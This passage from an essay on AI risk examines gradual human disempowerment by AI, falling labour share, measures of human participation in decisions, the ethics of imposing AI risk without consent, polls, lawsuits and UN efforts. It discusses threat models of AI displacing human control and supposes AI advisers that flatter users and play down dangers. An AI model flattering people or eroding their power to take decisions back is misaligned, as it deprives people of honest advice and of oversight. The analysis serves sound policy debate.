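Davidson concedes that economic and political pressures could leave most people powerless while a small elite stays in control. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most people, though, losing influence to a few owners would be about as bad as losing it to nobody in particular. The difference matters more for prevention, since a small group of owners can be identified, regulated and taxed.

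### Whether aligned AI would warn people

Davidson also argues that if developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable AI advisers to warn them that they are losing control. Only a few dozen people in a few countries and companies would then have to agree on a remedy. Because the process is gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond better than they could now.

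A warning helps people who do not know what is happening, but the hammer company's owner might know and still automate, because otherwise the company would go out of business. AI advisers could help rivals negotiate a limit, but the rivals would still have to divide the gains and trust one another. It also matters whom the advisers serve. An AI that faithfully served a tax authority would try to collect tax efficiently, and might never raise the question of whether citizens were losing influence over the authority.

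People may not want the warning either. Davidson, making the best case he can that everyone could lose power, imagines people gradually coming to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and dismissing anyone who uses a more truthful one. Waiting to respond is also risky if people lose the ability to respond in the meantime. After twenty years, the former tax inspectors will have forgotten their trade, and nobody will have trained replacements.

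### Whether this time is different

Tractors, looms and computers replaced workers without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was because each machine took over a limited range of tasks, so people moved to other work, and employers and governments still depended on them. If AI and robots became better than people at nearly everything, displaced workers would have no other work to move to. The argument is sound if AI becomes that capable and businesses adopt it widely, but they give no reason to expect either to happen quickly.

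In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI and sees no reason to think that AIs would collude against humanity, since Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to cooperate much with each other. But the argument for gradual displacement doesn't depend on collusion, since the hammer companies automate because they compete. It also assumes only that institutions needed people more in the past than they will in future, not that people were fully in control. Widespread ownership of AI would be a real safeguard if it lasts.

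Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more damaging criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology is advanced enough to displace most people, and thinks the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society more than its arrival.

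Local opposition to data centres supports Jedlička's view that people will not slide into powerlessness without a struggle. The struggle's success depends on its timing, because workers who strike while companies need them have far more bargaining power than those who wait until the machines are running. Conflict could also speed up automation if employers decide that robots are less trouble than workers.

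### What the evidence shows so far

If institutions were coming to need workers less, workers' share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of American nonfarm business output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960.

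Most of this fall came before modern AI. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, attributes it to workers' weaker bargaining power, globalisation and earlier technology. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Labour's share has fallen by an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1960, and at that rate it would take more than 260 years to reach zero. The argument therefore depends on the decline speeding up sharply, which these figures do not yet show.

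Workers are also not getting poorer on average. Hours worked rose 0.2 percent over the past year, and hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation. Workers are receiving a smaller share of a larger total, which resembles relative disempowerment, although income is only a rough guide to influence. But the figures show that labour's share can shrink for decades in a democracy without voters reversing the trend.

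Some evidence suggests that a similar process could affect shared knowledge. Acemoglu et al. (2026) cite an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well and produced more similar essays. In their model, described in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning and so add less to the general knowledge that everyone shares. The model also implies that moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but that very accurate AI does more harm than good, and that past a tipping point shared knowledge may not recover. The model is theoretical, and the experiment measured individual memory over a short period, so neither shows that societies are already losing knowledge.

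*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs of disempowerment. It counts deferring to an AI as harmful only when a person ends up with a distorted picture of reality, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts on them. The paper predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AIs before competition from AIs working alone. Such teams would give some workers more influence for a time and might hide the longer-term trend.

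### Safe systems and an unsafe process

Every AI system in the hammer example could pass a safety review, because the robots injure nobody, the accounting agents do not lie, and the tax authority's system does what officials ask. A safety case covers one system in one use, so even a perfect case for each system would not show that people could still change course after institutions adopted all of them. Better systems could make the problem worse, because institutions hand over more decisions to systems they trust.

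Moon and Boudreaux note that existing AI evaluations do not measure effects on human decision-making. They suggest doing so by counting the smallest groups that can settle a decision and checking who belongs to them. In an invented example, a five-member board decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems fill two seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human, and the people can outvote the AI members only if all three agree. If AI systems fill a third seat, they can settle every question without the people, who can no longer settle any by themselves. In the worst case in Moon and Boudreaux's model, one small group decides every question.

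They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure, and regular checks on whether institutions could return decisions to people. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. Even with such rules, tired officials could approve whatever the machine proposed, leaving people with only formal control. The rules would also cost money, so a company that adopted them alone would lose business to rivals that did not.

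A ban on superintelligence until it is safe would not prevent gradual displacement, because systems well short of superintelligence could do most of the work in a factory or a tax office. A slower pace would help only if governments used the time to spread ownership and keep their own expertise. Davidson warns that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably served people better could also be a serious mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a good reason to delegate many decisions, but it does not justify giving up the power to take them back.

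### Whether drift could satisfy a successionist

Most people who would accept replacement set conditions, such as that the successors be conscious, live well and take over without force. Gradual disempowerment might involve no force, but nothing in the process selects for the other conditions. A factory owner buys the robot that makes hammers most cheaply, whether or not it is conscious. Derek Shiller's case for replacement depends on designers choosing their successors' traits for the successors' own good, but competing companies would choose those traits for profit. If consciousness made a machine slower or harder to manage, competition would tend to remove it.

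Consent is also doubtful, because each owner and official agreed to one change and nobody agreed to the total. Richard Sutton wants change to be voluntary, but a succession is not voluntary just because each purchase that led to it was. A later vote might not fix this. Davidson describes how people who profit from handing resources to AI could take up successionism because it justifies what they are already doing. Their approval would then be a result of the gradual displacement, and weak evidence that it had turned out well.

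Someone who cares only about the final outcome could still welcome gradual displacement if it produced flourishing, conscious machines. But they would need a way to check that it had, and enough remaining influence to stop the displacement if it had not. Successionists who are serious about their conditions therefore have almost as much reason to resist gradual disempowerment as people who want humanity to stay in charge. The exception is anyone who would accept whatever wins the competition, including machines that feel nothing.

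## Who is entitled to accept the risk

Nearly everyone endangered by superintelligence will have had no part in building it, whether it arrives through one deliberate launch or many small decisions. In Bostrom's and Jones's models, a launch is worth the risk when the expected gain is large enough. A person could use such a calculation to decide what risk to take with their own life, but it doesn't follow that anyone else may take that risk for them.

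### Four ways to justify imposing a risk

One answer is that expected benefit is enough to justify the risk. Governments reason this way when they decide which roads to repair, and no public body could work without doing something similar. But a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has 40 years left to live, that launching an advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that success gives half the population another 100 years and the other half nothing. Average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 85.5. It rises to 133 for the half who would benefit and falls to 38 for the rest, who would be risking death entirely for other people's benefit.

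Requiring everyone's actual consent would prevent this, but also almost everything else. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, roughly one person in 6,700, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. With AI, any one of eight billion people could block development permanently by refusing. Sick people could add that they never consented to a ban that keeps a cure from them. They have a strong claim to help, but that does not usually include a right to endanger everyone else.

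A third approach is to consider what informed and reasonable people would agree to. This explains why mass vaccination is acceptable even if a vaccine kills one child in a million, since every child is safer with it. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging risks by each person's prospects beforehand. By that test, the half who gain nothing in the example have good reason to refuse. Even if everyone's prospects improved, a cautious person could reasonably prefer 40 safe years to a 95 percent chance of 140. Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts also applies, because people are not bound by an agreement they never made.

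The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that people may expose someone to a risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people endangered by cars also travel in them or buy goods that arrive by road. A launch could be made to qualify too. In the example, a guarantee of about 2.1 extra years, about a fiftieth of what the others gain, would bring the excluded half back to 40 expected years. A fair share would be much larger, and the guarantee would have to bind those who gain before the launch, while the excluded half could still refuse.

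Paying for the harm afterwards is not an alternative, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, and smaller catastrophes might be too large to insure. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Sharing a risk does not give developers the authority to accept it for everyone else. The fact that they would die too is some evidence that they are sincere, but a bus driver has no authority to race a train to a level crossing with passengers on board, even though he risks his own life as well. Developers also stand to receive far more of the gains than most of the people who share the danger.

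### Patients and research subjects

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery reflects the fear of dying better than it reflects the rules of medical consent. A surgeon who is certain an operation is best must still accept a competent adult's refusal. Doctors may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and will die without treatment, but not when the patient is awake and has said no.

American law also lets some dying patients try drugs that regulators have not approved. The law can allow this because the patient who takes the drug bears nearly all the risk. Launching a superintelligence would also put people at risk who had not agreed to it.

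Launching the first superintelligence would be closer to an experiment than to an operation, because there is no record like the one that lets a heart surgeon tell a patient how many earlier patients died. Rules for research are stricter than rules for treatment because a researcher wants something besides the subject's good, such as knowledge or a product. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, makes voluntary consent essential and lets subjects leave at any time. It forbids experiments likely to kill or disable, except perhaps where the experimenters are subjects too. AI developers might fit that exception, but they would still need everyone else's consent, and nobody could leave the experiment.

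The closest medical precedent for going ahead without consent is an American rule from 1996 on emergency research. Researchers may enrol patients who cannot consent if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, they may benefit, and there is no time to find a relative to decide for them. The researchers must first consult the community the patients come from. Humanity clearly fails the condition that patients be unable to consent, because most people can say yes or no, although someone who regards ageing as a fatal disease could argue that it meets most of the other conditions.

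### What people say when asked

The best-known figures come from a poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that included the enormous benefits supporters expected and the extreme risks critics warned of. Sixty-four percent then said developers should never build it, or should build it only once it was shown to be safe and controllable.

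That figure combines two groups who want different things. Thirty percent chose "never", so only about 34 percent chose the conditional answer, which matches the Statement. If the "never" group still said no after scientists had shown a system to be safe, support could not rise above 70 percent. Whether that would be "strong public buy-in" is unclear.

The other well-known figure, 5 percent, is the share who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents this as support for the status quo. But about another 11 percent were content to leave development to normal business processes, which also describes the status quo. When Max Tegmark, quoted by Hardin, claims that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race, he counts these people as opponents, along with everyone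 who was unsure.

Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64 percent. That poll, from May 2023, asked whether AI threatens humanity, and 61 percent thought it did. This is a different question, because a person can believe AI is a threat and still want AI development to continue.

A newer Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults comes closer. It was conducted online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports the results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll published in October.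 Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* gives the American results of a September poll by the firm Public First for Politico.

| American poll, autumn 2026 | What people chose between | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI would be good, or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Safe development matters more, or staying ahead does | 73% | 23% |
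| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, or about right or too slowly | 64% | 35% |
| Public First | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% | 31% |
| Data for Progress | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, or oppose it | 68% | 25% |

More people favoured caution in every poll, but the margins varied widely. Support for a pause was 20 points higher in the poll about the bill than in Public First's. The samples differed, and the bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a supporter might have wanted only one of them. People put safety first when a poll makes them choose between safety and speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, did not make them choose. Most wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it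 completely.

Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Romanian news report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, published by Digi24, support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, while 30 to 40 percent in each country wanted to continue. The Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that the firm questioned more than 2,000 people in each country from 13 to 15 September. It also reports that among Americans who had voted for Trump, 44 percent supported a pause and 40 percent opposed one.

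These six countries hold about 8 percent of the world's people. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that none of AI's developers had "been asking humanity if this is OK" and that his institute had, but it had asked only 2,000 Americans. A majority in China or India might think differently.

Polls also measure opinions that many people have hardly had time to form. In an undated American survey, Public First's *What does the public*, 44 percent of respondents did not know that leading labs were trying to create superintelligence. Better information might not increase support, though. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72 percent of those who knew most about current AI rejected superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least. People who worked with AI were more favourable, perhaps because they understood it better or earned their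 living from it. About half of them supported unrestricted development.

Polls are therefore much better evidence that consent is missing than that it exists. If only 16 percent accept development on present terms, no plausible rewording of the question would produce strong support. But a future poll showing 70 percent in favour would still record only what a sample thought that week, and the other 30 percent would face the same risk of death. Real buy-in would need a binding decision by a legislature or a referendum, made after people had heard the evidence and while rejection was still possible.

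### Companies and national regulators

Companies have been making the decision so far. They know the most about their systems, which is a good reason to hear their advice but not to let them choose how much danger other people face. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern about AI comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could take away any authority held by METR, the evaluator working inside the company. Americans seem to share Karpf's doubts. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, companies came fourth among the bodies that people wanted to decide about advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

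Scientists can say how large a risk is, but not how much risk other people should bear. Elected governments have a better claim to decide that, because voters can remove them and they already accept risks for their citizens when they license nuclear power stations. One weakness is that industry may capture the regulator, especially if the regulator relies on companies for its data. Karpf fears that industry will capture embedded evaluators in much the same way. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already enforce existing rules far more aggressively.

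A government could also misuse the power to block a model, for example by keeping the strongest systems for its own army and police. Published evidence and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers, though a secret military project could evade these safeguards. Many Americans do not trust their government with this power. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, and that few people think either party would do better. About 96 percent of people live outside the United States and have no vote there.

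### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more advanced models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* explains that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that the danger has forced the nonprofits to divert money from their other work. According to Athrappully, they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

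Such an order would freeze the companies at different levels, so a company that was behind could not legally catch up, even to a level its rival already sold. Companies outside the suit, including Chinese ones, could continue.

Other plaintiffs want courts to set conditions on AI development. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure it is aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which researchers cannot agree on.

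A court can make companies hand over internal documents and question their executives under oath, which few other bodies have managed. It is less suited to deciding how much risk a whole society should run, because it hears only the parties before it. OpenAI used this argument against a Hawaii resident who sued to keep its products out of the state until it could show adequate safety measures, a suit the plaintiff describes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. According to Today Headline's reprint of the essay, OpenAI said that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, and the plaintiff answered that neither had done anything. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September also urged caution about suing to prevent a disaster that has not happened. The nonprofits' case may bring evidence to light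 that legislators can use even if it fails, but if it succeeds, a few judges will have made a decision for the whole world that governments avoided.

### The United Nations

A danger to everyone seems to call for a body that represents everyone. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight. At the close of the summit he asked only that they begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that the UN was "not adequately equipped" for this.

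The UN has made a start with a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, announced in its *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, but neither can forbid a training run. At the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed putting pressure on companies by letting them into a country's market only if they accepted the principles of the Paris Call. That could work on companies that need foreign customers, but not on a government building AI for itself.

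Even a strong UN would represent governments, many of them unelected, so a treaty signed by every state could still lack the consent of a large part of humanity. But the people of small and poor countries would at least have a representative in the negotiations, which they do not have when a company in California decides.

### Those who have no vote

About two billion people are under 15, and their parents can make medical decisions for them only within limits. If research offers a healthy child no benefit, American rules normally let parents enrol the child only when the risk is minimal. Parents could accept more risk from an AI that might greatly lengthen their children's lives. But a child with 70 years ahead has more to lose from haste than a grandparent does, since the old and the sick gain most from an early launch.

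Future generations cannot be consulted. If they count, as they do on the impersonal view, they have the most at stake, and any vote among the living will give them too little weight. Governments can appoint someone to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review and advise public bodies but cannot block their decisions. An advocate with a veto would have more effect, but would have to guess the wishes of people whose values may differ greatly from ours.

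If some AI systems can suffer, then people who create, alter or delete them owe them some consideration. But giving them a vote would create two problems. A company could copy a system a million times and outvote a city, and since developers shape what a system wants, they could train it to agree to anything. Until someone solves both problems, people can protect machines' interests by law, as they do those of animals, without counting machines' consent.

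### Whether successionists could ever have the authority

Advocates of replacement would need people's consent to the end of humanity itself, not just to a risk of it, because they would count that outcome as a success. Even if the machines' future would be far better than ours, that would not remove the need for consent, just as a doctor who is right about an operation still may not perform it on a patient who refuses. A strict utilitarian would reject that comparison, but would then have to trust their own judgment about machine consciousness against nearly everyone's wishes, when nobody could correct a mistake.

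A majority vote would not be enough to justify replacement either. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they can win the next one, but after replacement there would be no human voters left. There is also no sign that a majority favors replacement. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 65 percent called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

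Shiller and Sutton both say the change should be voluntary, so by their own standards they need consent they do not have. Successionists are entitled to decline to have children, to argue for their view and, if it ever becomes possible, to turn themselves into machines. But if even a few people refused to be replaced, the successors would have to leave them somewhere to live and the means to defend it, so humanity would not have been replaced.
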